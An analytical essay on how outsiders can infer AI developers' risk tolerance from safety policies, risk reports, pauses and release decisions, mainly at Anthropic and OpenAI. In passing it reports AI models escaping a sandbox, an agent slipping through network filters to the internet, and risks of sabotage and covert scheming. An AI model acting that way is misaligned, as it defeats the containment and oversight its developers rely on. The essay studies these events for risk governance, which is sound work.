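Other industries do state how likely a given harm may be. Koessler and colleagues cite American aviation rules, under which a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. In British nuclear power, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million.

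AI developers can be just as exact about capabilities. Anthropic counts its threshold for AI that automates AI research as met if, among other conditions, it observes or expects progress at twice the normal rate. If the effective scale of AI training grows 9-fold in a normal year, it would grow 81-fold in a year at double the rate. But this threshold doesn't show how likely a catastrophe would be at that speed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

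### Adjectives and adverbs

Policies usually use a word such as "significantly" where they might give a probability. The table shows some examples. Those for the other companies come from *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), which compares the policies in force in October 2025.

| Developer | Wording |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Attackers should not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm |
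| OpenAI | It may relax safeguards if this does not "meaningfully increase" the overall risk of severe harm |
| Google DeepMind | It may adjust security if a model's capabilities are not "meaningfully different" from those of less secure public models |
| Meta | A threshold depends on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario |
| Amazon | It assesses whether a model gives a "material" uplift beyond existing tools |

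Two people could agree that a model raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points and still disagree about whether the increase is significant.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the policies of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would score 54%. Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance.

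The scores measure written commitments, so a careful company with a vague policy would score badly. They also predate Anthropic's 2026 revisions. Stelling and colleagues found that vague policies make it hard to predict a company's decisions and to tell afterwards whether it kept its word. Many policies use phrases such as "may consider" for steps as important as a pause in development, and leave it unclear who has the final say. Stelling and colleagues also point out that a company without an explicit risk tolerance still sets one implicitly through its choice of safeguards. An outsider then has to infer the tolerance from those safeguards, much as one might infer a doctor's threshold from prescriptions.

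### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023, listing the controls required at each level of capability. Version 2.0, in October 2024, made the tests and safeguards more flexible but kept a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". Anthropic now describes this earlier policy as a promise to bring its models' absolute risk down to "acceptable levels" regardless of what other developers did. The promise implied a pause if the safeguards weren't ready. The policy didn't define acceptable risk as a probability.

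Anthropic dropped the unconditional promise in version 3.0, released in February 2026. It argues that the total risk depends on every developer. If one paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. It now separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to following the recommendations on its own.

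Version 3.4 dates from July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. In it, Anthropic commits to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
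| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument for safety | Delay as needed until Anthropic at least matches their reduction of risk |

Neither commitment applies if a careless competitor is close behind, or if Anthropic can't tell how careful or how close its competitors are, which it expects to happen often. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, and it did pause the general release of new advanced models in November 2026, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and that Anthropic would stop if it came to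 believe that nobody could build AI safely. This is a kind of limit on acceptable risk, but Amodei doesn't attach a probability to it.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed Anthropic's latest risk assessment in *Anthropic Risk Report*, criticizes such revisions. He expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, Anthropic or a rival will change the threshold or find another way round it. He argues that advance commitments are meant to bind a company when it would rather not comply, because a company in a hurry to release a model will find reasons why the rule shouldn't count. He accepts that rules must sometimes loosen, but wants much stronger justification for changing them when a decision is pending. Stelling and colleagues, writing before version 3, found that several companies had weakened commitments without clear justification.

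Anthropic publishes a log of its changes and the reasons for them, which answers part of this criticism. Its argument about careless rivals is also coherent. But the revision makes its conduct harder to interpret. Under the old promise, an observer who trusted the company could infer from a release that it considered the model's absolute risk acceptable. Now a release could also mean that Anthropic considers the risk too high but thinks withholding the model would make things worse.

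### Safeguards that depend on competitors

That second reason is based on marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what would exist anyway. Williams and colleagues, of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), consider this a sensible measure in general, but they are more worried when the baseline is a competitor's model. At least six of the thirteen organisations that had published safety policies by October 2025 referred to this kind of comparison, explicitly or implicitly: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

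Between 2023 and 2025, three developers adopted clauses that let them loosen their safeguards in response to what other developers did. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. The 2024 version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent measures. OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025, but promised to announce any such change and to stay more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind introduced a broad clause in February 2025 and removed it in September, keeping a narrower one about security.

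To use such a clause properly, a company has to establish three things:

1. The competitor's model really has the dangerous capability.
2. The competitor's safeguards really are weaker.
3. Lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk.

Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can do this reliably. Developers struggle to assess even their own models, and rivals keep some safeguards secret. The third condition also fails for any harm that grows with the number of users, such as bad medical advice. Two models with different strengths may also be more dangerous together than either alone.

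Even when developers' comparisons are accurate, total risk can gradually rise. Suppose the yearly risk of some catastrophe is 1%, and each developer in turn accepts any step that raises the total by no more than a tenth of its current level. After ten steps of the maximum size, the risk is 2.6%, although no single step looked large. Williams and colleagues remark that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it relax safety measures by arguing that a competitor had killed more passengers.

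Anthropic's current policy has some protection against this. If the company relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead while industry-wide risk is high, it must publish its comparison with competitors and the benefits it expects. If that argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must both approve. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the total. That acknowledgment would help an observer more than any of the competitor clauses, because it would show which kind of risk the company had accepted.

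### "Very low" and "low"

Version 3 also introduced regular Risk Reports, which Anthropic (2026) said would "quantify risk" across its deployed models. The main conclusions of the August 2026 report are in graded words. According to the headings of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), expected harm from known misalignment is "low", and severe misalignment that is pervasive but unknown is "very unlikely". If such misalignment exists, catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". (Misalignment here means, roughly, that a model is working towards something its developers would object to.)

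The report has a formula behind these words. For each kind of misalignment,

risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that nothing prevents

Anthropic's report uses phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely" instead of numbers, so readers can reach very different estimates of the risk. Suppose one reader takes "very unlikely" to mean a 0.1% chance that pervasive misalignment exists, and "somewhat likely" to mean a 70% chance that the safeguards work. The chance that the misalignment exists and the safeguards fail is then 0.1% × 30%, or 0.03%. A reader who takes the same phrases to mean 5% and 50% gets 2.5%, about 80 times as much. On automated research, Anthropic writes that the probabilities are hard to assess and that "we do not have consensus on a specific likelihood".

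Verbal ratings can at least show the direction of change. In February 2026, Anthropic rated the overall risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible". It then rated the risk from the more capable Claude Mythos Preview as "very low" too, though higher than before. In August it rated misalignment risk as "low". According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but chose the higher rating because it had become less certain, citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The change therefore reflects lower confidence at least as much as a higher estimate of the risk.

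Mowshowitz notes that the grades have no strict definition, and would call the risk "medium". One objection is that the report rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low" on its own, so the total that includes it can hardly be "very low".

A grade can also turn out to be wrong. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026), the August report disclosed that filters against bioweapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors, and it downgraded a verdict from February. To infer Anthropic's risk tolerance from what it did in the spring, an observer should use the grade Anthropic believed then, not the corrected one.

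### Whether to state a number

Koessler and colleagues think developers should define numerical risk thresholds, such as a limit on how much a model may raise the chance that criminals cause a certain amount of damage. A limit set in advance makes it harder for a company to decide that whatever risk it has found is acceptable. It also lets the company spend its safety budget consistently across dangers, and change its safeguards without changing its aim. Stelling and colleagues add that publishing the figure would make any later weakening of the threshold visible.

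The main argument against relying on such a limit is that nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. Suppose a developer will accept a 0.1% yearly chance that its model enables a biological attack. It thinks 20 groups a year might try, so it can allow each a 0.005% chance of succeeding. It then sets its capability threshold at the level where the model would give a group that chance. If 200 groups try, the risk at the threshold is 1%, ten times the limit. Anthropic's own tests illustrate how uncertain the inputs are. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), from Axios, quotes the company's August report, in which it said it was "less confident" in one assessment of its strongest internal model than in earlier reports, partly because its most concrete tests no longer register improvements.

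A limit also gives a company a reason to produce low estimates. If the evidence is compatible with anything from 0.3% to 3% and the limit is 1%, a developer that wants to release its model can settle on 0.8%. Somebody also has to decide how to weigh deaths against medical advances, how much safeguards may cost, and how cautious to be when the estimates are poor. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to make these decisions.

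Their compromise is to use risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds, and to base most decisions on those. Risk estimates could also inform a decision directly, but should not determine it until the estimates improve. This seems a good way to handle unreliable estimates. A company shouldn't follow an unreliable number mechanically, but it can still publish it. The temptation to produce convenient estimates is harder to deal with. Using words such as "low" instead of numbers doesn't remove it, because a company can choose "low" as easily as 0.8%, and outsiders will find the word harder to dispute.

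If a developer published honest numerical risk estimates, an observer could infer from each release that the developer tolerates at least the estimated risk, even if it named no limit. The same inference works for a rocket launch with a known risk estimate. If the developer describes the risk only as "low", the observer must know what it means by "low" to infer such a minimum.

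## What AI developers' decisions reveal about their risk tolerance

Few developers publish risk estimates, but outsiders can see many of their decisions and use them to infer how much risk they tolerate. Between May 2025 and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released some models, restricted others, and several times stopped work and started again. A developer that goes ahead tolerates at least the risk it saw. If it holds back because of risk, it tolerates less than that.

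### Total risk and added risk

Even an observer who knew a developer's risk estimates could misread its decision. Suppose a firm puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 15% if it builds its next model and 14% if it doesn't, because rivals will build similar models anyway. If the firm builds the model and judges by total risk, it must tolerate at least a 15% chance of catastrophe, but if it judges by marginal risk, the observer learns only that it is willing to add one percentage point.

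The table compares two such firms. One accepts any total risk up to 20%, and the other accepts any action that adds at most 2 percentage points of risk.

| Risk if the firm proceeds | Risk if it doesn't | Firm with a 20% limit on total risk | Firm with a 2-point limit on added risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 14% | Proceeds | Proceeds |
| 15% | 5% | Proceeds | Holds back |
| 30% | 29% | Holds back | Proceeds |
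| 30% | 5% | Holds back | Holds back |

The firms act differently only when a project adds a lot of risk to a small total or a little risk to a large one. An observer who never sees such a case can't tell which limit a firm applies, even if they have both estimates.

A developer that thinks it is more careful than its rivals may believe that going ahead lowers the total risk. In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), RogerDearnaley illustrates Anthropic's position with an 80% chance that things go well if it moves quickly and a 60% chance if someone else in the race does. A company with these beliefs would proceed even if it refused to add any risk, because proceeding would lower the risk from 40% to 20%.

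Readers in the same discussion disagree widely about how likely Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks doom is. RogerDearnaley says that Amodei has repeatedly put the chance at 15 to 25%. Another reader guesses that Amodei would put it very low, possibly under 1%, if Anthropic reached superintelligence first. Both could be right, because the first figure covers AI from every developer and the second assumes that Anthropic gets there first. But an observer who used the wrong figure would misjudge the risk Amodei accepts by a factor of 15 or more.

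### Safeguards for Claude Opus 4

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stronger protections against theft of the model and against its use to make biological and similar weapons. Anthropic said it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the capability threshold for these safeguards, though it had not established this.

The threshold formula also applies to the decision to add the safeguards. Let q be the probability that the model needs them, S the harm from adding them needlessly, and D the harm from leaving them out when the model needs them. Adding them is worthwhile when q is at least S / (S + D). Anthropic's decision shows that it did not require proof that the model needed the safeguards before adding them. Any more precise conclusion about its risk tolerance depends on its estimate of q, which it did not publish. If it thought q was 30%, it treated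 missing safeguards as at least 2.3 times as bad as needless ones. If it thought q was 5%, it treated them as at least 19 times as bad.

These ratios describe how Anthropic weighs a precaution against its drawbacks, not how much risk it would accept once the precaution was in place. The release of Opus 4 in May is better evidence of that, though it sets only a minimum. Anthropic later argued that the risk of sabotage by Opus 4 and its successor, Opus 4.1, was "very low but not negligible", according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). If Anthropic already believed this when it released Opus 4, it tolerates at least a "very low" risk of sabotage.

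Anthropic's policy at the time also called for the safeguards whenever the company could not show that a model was below the threshold. A company worried about weapons and one that only wanted to follow its published rules would both have added the safeguards, so the decision is weak evidence for one motive over the other.

Anthropic's actions also differed from its announcement. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a gap in the filters for contractors that lasted from May 2025, when the safeguards began, to April 2026. An observer who relied on the announcement would have underestimated the risk Anthropic was taking. However, the gap is poor evidence of a high risk tolerance unless someone at the company knew about it and chose to leave it open, because overlooking a risk does not show a willingness to take it.

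### One model in two versions

Anthropic's release of its Mythos models offers a cleaner comparison. In November 2026, it released one underlying model under two names, as *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* explains. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2.

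If Anthropic offered Fable to everyone but not Mythos because of risk, its tolerance for a general release lies between the risk of offering Fable to everyone and the risk of offering Mythos to everyone. For example, if the yearly chance of a catastrophe were 0.1% with Fable and 2% with Mythos, the tolerance would be between 0.1% and 2%. Anthropic has not published either probability, so an observer can't tell where the actual range lies.

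Because the two versions share one underlying model, running costs are unlikely to explain why only Mythos is restricted. This weakens the rival explanation that the company might be limiting access to save computing power and calling it caution. Fear of lawsuits or bad publicity could still explain the restriction, because a company with either fear would restrict the version that could do more harm even if it didn't care about the harm itself.

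### OpenAI's pauses and the missing standard for resuming

During limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks, OpenAI staff saw failures that their existing tests had not captured and paused access, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026). They restored limited access after building new tests, improving the model's alignment and adding monitoring that follows a whole sequence of actions.

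A pause and a restart are more informative together than either is alone, because they concern the same model under different safeguards. If risk was the only thing that changed, then

risk with the new safeguards ≤ OpenAI's tolerance < risk without them

To test the safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved. The monitoring caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones it missed to be of low severity. This suggests that the risk fell, but doesn't give the before and after rates that an observer would need to bound OpenAI's risk tolerance. If serious incidents had fallen from one in 1,000 tasks to one in 10,000, for example, the observer could place the tolerance between those rates.

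Critics complained that OpenAI had published no standard for resuming. If a model reaches "Critical", the most dangerous level in OpenAI's policy, the company will halt development until it has "specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard", but the policy also has no criteria for meeting that standard. Developers have generally set their precise thresholds for the capabilities that call for action, and have been much vaguer about the evidence that would let them start again.

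A company may restart paused work because the risk has fallen below a fixed tolerance, or because its tolerance has risen as the pause became more expensive. Outsiders cannot tell which from the restart alone. Suppose a company pauses at a risk of 3% and resumes at 1%. If it had announced a limit of 1% beforehand, the restart would show that it kept to its limit. Without the announcement, its original limit might have been 0.5%, and it might have lost patience and raised it.

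The day after describing the pause, OpenAI disclosed an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident arose from a test in which OpenAI had left the new safeguards off to measure the model's hacking ability. A risk tolerance inferred from everyday internal use would therefore have been a poor guide to the risk OpenAI was taking in its tests. OpenAI probably did not foresee that risk in full, so the incident is better evidence that it misjudged the risk than that it was willing to accept a high one.

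In August, OpenAI stopped its frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. On 20 September, an agent in a training run found a gap in the company's network filters and reached the public internet, and OpenAI paused training again. This time it stated a condition for resuming, which IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes. The company had to confirm that it had closed the gap and then do further adversarial testing. It resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). This was an improvement on July because outsiders could at least ask whether OpenAI had completed the steps, but the condition did not specify how low the risk had to be.

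Pauses of this kind are weak evidence of a developer's risk tolerance because almost any company would stop after such an incident. If, for example, a cautious developer would pause 95% of the time and a risk-tolerant one 80% of the time, the likelihood ratio favoring caution after one pause is 1.19. Three pauses after three separate incidents would raise it only to about 1.7, even if the decisions were independent.

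Public pressure may also have influenced these decisions. Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed an open letter on slowing AI development before they paused training in the late summer. Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result of the letter. One popular commentator welcomed the pauses but wanted companies to act "proactively" next time, before a loss of control.

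### A threshold that Anthropic expected to cross

Anthropic made its statement of 10 November 2026 in a legal document. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public and revised its prospectus twice in about two weeks. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the versions.

| Date | What the prospectus said about faster AI research |
|---|---|
| 26 October | Anthropic might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
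| 2 November | This had already happened in the past, and Anthropic "may imminently meet" its threshold |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models |

A day before the last revision, Anthropic wrote that it did not think its newest model, Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is going.

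Anthropic declared the threshold met based on a forecast, which rules out the hypothesis that it acts only on past results. This is a sensible way to use such a threshold, because by the time test scores show faster progress, the research behind them is already finished.

Anthropic's disclosure is much weaker evidence that the company tolerates little risk. The threshold is not a limit on risk, and crossing it did not oblige the company to stop. The policy's plans for this stage include recording critical development work, watching for insider threats from both people and AI systems, and testing alignment more systematically. Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications". A company selling shares also has a legal reason to disclose anything that might later look like a hidden risk, so a developer with a high tolerance for risk could well have made the same statement.

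### What METR's reviews add

To infer a developer's risk tolerance, an observer needs to know how large the developer thought the risk was. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports provide part of this information, because METR's staff formed their own view after seeing nonpublic material.

METR reviewed the August 2026 report and agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had by 15 July was low. Anthropic's decision to keep using those models therefore rules out the possibility that it would refuse even a low risk, but leaves it equally likely to be cautious or reckless. METR's agreement makes an observer more confident that the risk was low, and so more confident that the decision reveals little about Anthropic's risk tolerance.

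METR agreed with Anthropic about the risk but disagreed about the capability threshold. In the public report, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that exceeding 2 overall "seems plausible". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

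METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, though Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Because METR still judged the risk to be low, it would be a mistake to treat the threshold as a limit on risk and conclude that Anthropic had perhaps exceeded its tolerance in July.

A reviewer can agree with a developer's risk claim without finding the developer's evidence adequate. In an earlier review, from May 2026, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of its February models automating research and causing a catastrophe was very low, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of its staff, and its summary had counted a missing answer as a "no". On that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed. It agreed because it had other reasons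 to think the model incapable of such research, including its own tests and the lack of public reports of the model automating any key field.

An estimate that rests on separate evidence is worth more to an observer than one that merely repeats the developer's. How far METR could work separately has varied:

- Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto or redact their review, but it made no redactions, and they changed none of their conclusions.
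- Before Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The tasks were too easy to put an upper limit on what the model could do. METR judged it likely unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.
- For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic provided internal data and interviews over about 11 weeks. It then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

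The redacted material included forecasts for future models. An observer interpreting the decision Anthropic announced on 30 November would most want those numbers, because the decision concerned a model that did not yet exist.

### What Anthropic delayed in November

Journalists described that decision differently. Lotz (2026) called it a training delay in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, while Johnson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic was pausing a release. Nolan's article referred to the release in its headline but to the training in its text.

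Amodei writes in his essay that Anthropic has postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of six weeks or more. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, so there was no finished model to release. The essay also mentions two other decisions, which Johnson quotes and conflates with this one. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the filters that detect misuse, and it had limited the internal use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring.

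Pausing releases limits the risk from customers, while delaying pretraining also postpones the risks of theft and internal use. According to Amodei, Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models needed a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. He added that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one prompted the decision. If so, the delay reveals more about risk tolerance than OpenAI's pauses do, since fewer companies would stop without such a prompt.

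### Four explanations for one delay

The simplest explanation for the delay is that Anthropic has a low risk tolerance, but a company with an ordinary tolerance would also delay if its private estimate of the risk had risen. The public can't see Anthropic's forecasts, but the company had just concluded that its research was speeding up, which could have raised its estimate. Amodei's denial of an incident doesn't rule this out, because an estimate can rise without one.

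The delay may also have done Anthropic little harm. Its shares rose by about 7% after the announcement. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the next weeks refining them anyway. RogerDearnaley noted that OpenAI had lost about as much time to its own safety problems that autumn, so Anthropic would fall less far behind. Amodei, however, calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

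The share price is weaker evidence than it seems that Anthropic sacrificed little. Anthropic made the decision before it knew how investors would react, so its risk tolerance has to be inferred from the losses it expected, not the losses that followed. Investors may also have been responding to something else in the essay. Anthropic also gave up more than time, since it had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders.

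Reputation is the remaining explanation. The announcement came 11 days after Anthropic's first day on the stock market. Nolan reports that more than 100 protesters gathered outside the company's headquarters that day, and that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared a few days earlier that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Some readers of StanislavKrym's post doubted that the company would fake a delay, since an employee might expose it and the gain would be small. This is a good argument that the delay is genuine, but a company can make a genuine sacrifice for the sake of its reputation.

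A single delay may reveal little about a company's risk tolerance. For example, suppose an observer gives a 20% probability to each of these four explanations and to a fifth, that none of them applies. The company has an unusually low risk tolerance only under the first. The table shows how likely the observer thinks the delay would be under each explanation. It also covers a hypothetical second decision, in which the company extends the delay in January even though its shares have fallen and a rival has released a better model. The likelihoods are invented for illustration.

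| Explanation | Chance of the delay | Probability after the delay | Chance of a costly extension | Probability after the extension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low tolerance | 60% | 27% | 50% | 43% |
| Higher private risk estimate | 60% | 27% | 50% | 43% |
| Low cost | 50% | 22% | 5% | 4% |
| Concern for reputation | 50% | 22% | 15% | 11% |
| None of these | 5% | 2% | 2% | Under 1% |

The delay favours a low tolerance over the fifth explanation by 12 to 1, but over either low cost or reputation by only 1.2 to 1. It does not favour a low tolerance over a higher private estimate. The probability of a low tolerance therefore rises only from 20% to 27%.

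A costly extension would nearly rule out the low-cost explanation and make the reputation explanation less likely. Low tolerance and a higher private estimate would remain equally likely, because both give the company the same reason to wait. An outside risk estimate could help distinguish them. Suppose an evaluator who had seen the company's forecasts reported that the risk had not risen. If such a report was 80% likely when the company's own estimate had not risen and 20% likely when it had, the probability of low tolerance would be 63% and that of a higher private estimate 16%.

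These explanations can overlap, and another observer would choose different likelihoods. Someone who thought a company concerned only with its image would almost never delay training could draw a stronger conclusion from the same event, but they would have to defend that assumption on grounds other than the delay itself.

### Whether developers will pay for caution

In January 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated how likely AI developers were to make what he called high-assurance safety cases, which are structured, auditable arguments that a company's AI is very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe. He suggested a standard of less than 0.25% total risk over the company's lifetime. If developers built AI that outperformed top human experts within four years, he thought they had less than a 20% chance of making such a case. He also thought that no developer would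 hold back on its own for lack of one.

Greenblatt argued that a strong safety case would need to show that security was good enough to stop the most capable governments from stealing the model, and that the AI was not secretly working against its developers. He thought that even very favourable evidence might reduce the probability of such scheming only to about 3%, 12 times his limit. He argued that closing these gaps could take many years, and that a company that waited that long would no longer be a leading developer.

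Greenblatt also estimated tolerances directly. He thought companies would probably continue even if they believed they were imposing a 5% existential risk each year, though some might stop if they put the risk above 50%. If he is right, the limit for those that might stop lies between these two figures. He would often prefer that a company notably more responsible than its rivals not stop, because it could use its AI to reduce the risk from theirs. The firm that estimates a risk of 15% if it proceeds and 14% if it doesn't reasons this way, as does one that sees an even better trade-off.

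Amodei thinks Anthropic's track record supports its strategy. He writes that the company has many times given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" to make choices that fitted its mission, such as delaying releases and internal use. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic sometimes makes short-term sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances force its decision in ways outsiders can't easily see. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* argues that the company dropped its last binding commitment, the promise to pause, before it filed to go public.

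The two positions conflict less than they appear to. Greenblatt expected even responsible companies to delay only briefly for safety, and six weeks is brief compared with the years he thought a strong safety case would need. If a delay like November's has a 40% chance on his view and a 50% chance on Amodei's, the likelihood ratio is 1.25 in favor of Amodei's view. If Anthropic instead stopped for two years because it couldn't make a strong safety case, and the chance of this was 1% on Greenblatt's view and 20% on Amodei's, the ratio would be 20.

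The delay does count against a stronger form of scepticism. In October, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that, apart from admitting outside evaluators, Anthropic would not slow down on its own. A month later it did, at least briefly. Anyone who shared that view should now think it more likely that Anthropic will accept some disadvantage without waiting for its rivals.

An assessment of Anthropic's risk tolerance should count its speed as well as its pauses. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported METR's estimate that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if all progress stopped for six weeks, a year at double speed would bring about 1.8 years of progress at the old rate. This speed is consistent with Amodei's position, since he wants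 the whole industry to slow down and doubts that one company can do much alone. But counting only Anthropic's costly delays overstates its restraint.

Greenblatt's prediction is also about AI more capable than the models involved in these decisions. METR judged the risk from Anthropic's July models low, so even a very cautious company might have kept using them. The decisions so far mostly show how developers behave when caution requires them to give up fairly little or the risk is fairly small.

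### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Some of the missing evidence is within the developers' power to provide. Other evidence will come only from decisions they have yet to make.

| What an observer could look for | What it would help to separate |
|---|---|
| Dated risk estimates for proceeding and for holding back | Low tolerance from a high estimate, and total risk from marginal risk |
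| The training schedule before the delay, and how the company used its computers during it | A real sacrifice from a cheap one |
| A costly delay that the company kept quiet | Concern about risk from concern for reputation |
| A standard for resuming, published before the restart | A fall in risk from a rise in tolerance |
| What a developer does once its rivals hold back too | A limit on total risk from a limit on marginal risk |

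January 2027 will provide an early test. Amodei has said that Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security. But Anthropic hasn't published what would satisfy it, so if it restarts on schedule, outsiders won't be able to tell from that alone whether it reduced the risk or simply waited six weeks.

Anthropic is trying out a 14-day waiting period before it uses a new model in research to improve later ones, as Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*. For the whole industry, Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days. The difference suggests that Anthropic would accept more caution if its competitors had to accept it too, so an observer who judged it only by what it does alone might overestimate the total risk it is content with. But a proposal commits Anthropic to little, and a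 company can support a law that it doesn't expect to pass. If Congress passed one, Anthropic's conduct while lawmakers worked out the details would be better evidence of its risk tolerance.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a rule that would make developers' decisions much easier to interpret. Independent assessors would estimate the risk from each company, and the government would require that risk to stay below a limit, such as a 1% existential risk per month. According to the proposal, this would take time to prepare and might be hard to carry out competently. The example limit is less strict than it sounds, because a company that ran a 1% risk every month would have about an 11% chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a year.

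Each decision to go ahead would then come with an outside estimate of the risk. If a company proceeded at an assessed risk of 0.8% a month and accepted the assessors' figure, an observer would know it tolerated at least that much risk. The observer still couldn't tell whether the company would have gone further without the law, because companies with tolerances of 1% and 20% would both stop at the legal limit. A company that stopped voluntarily at 0.4% while its rivals carried on to 0.9% would reveal much more about its tolerance.
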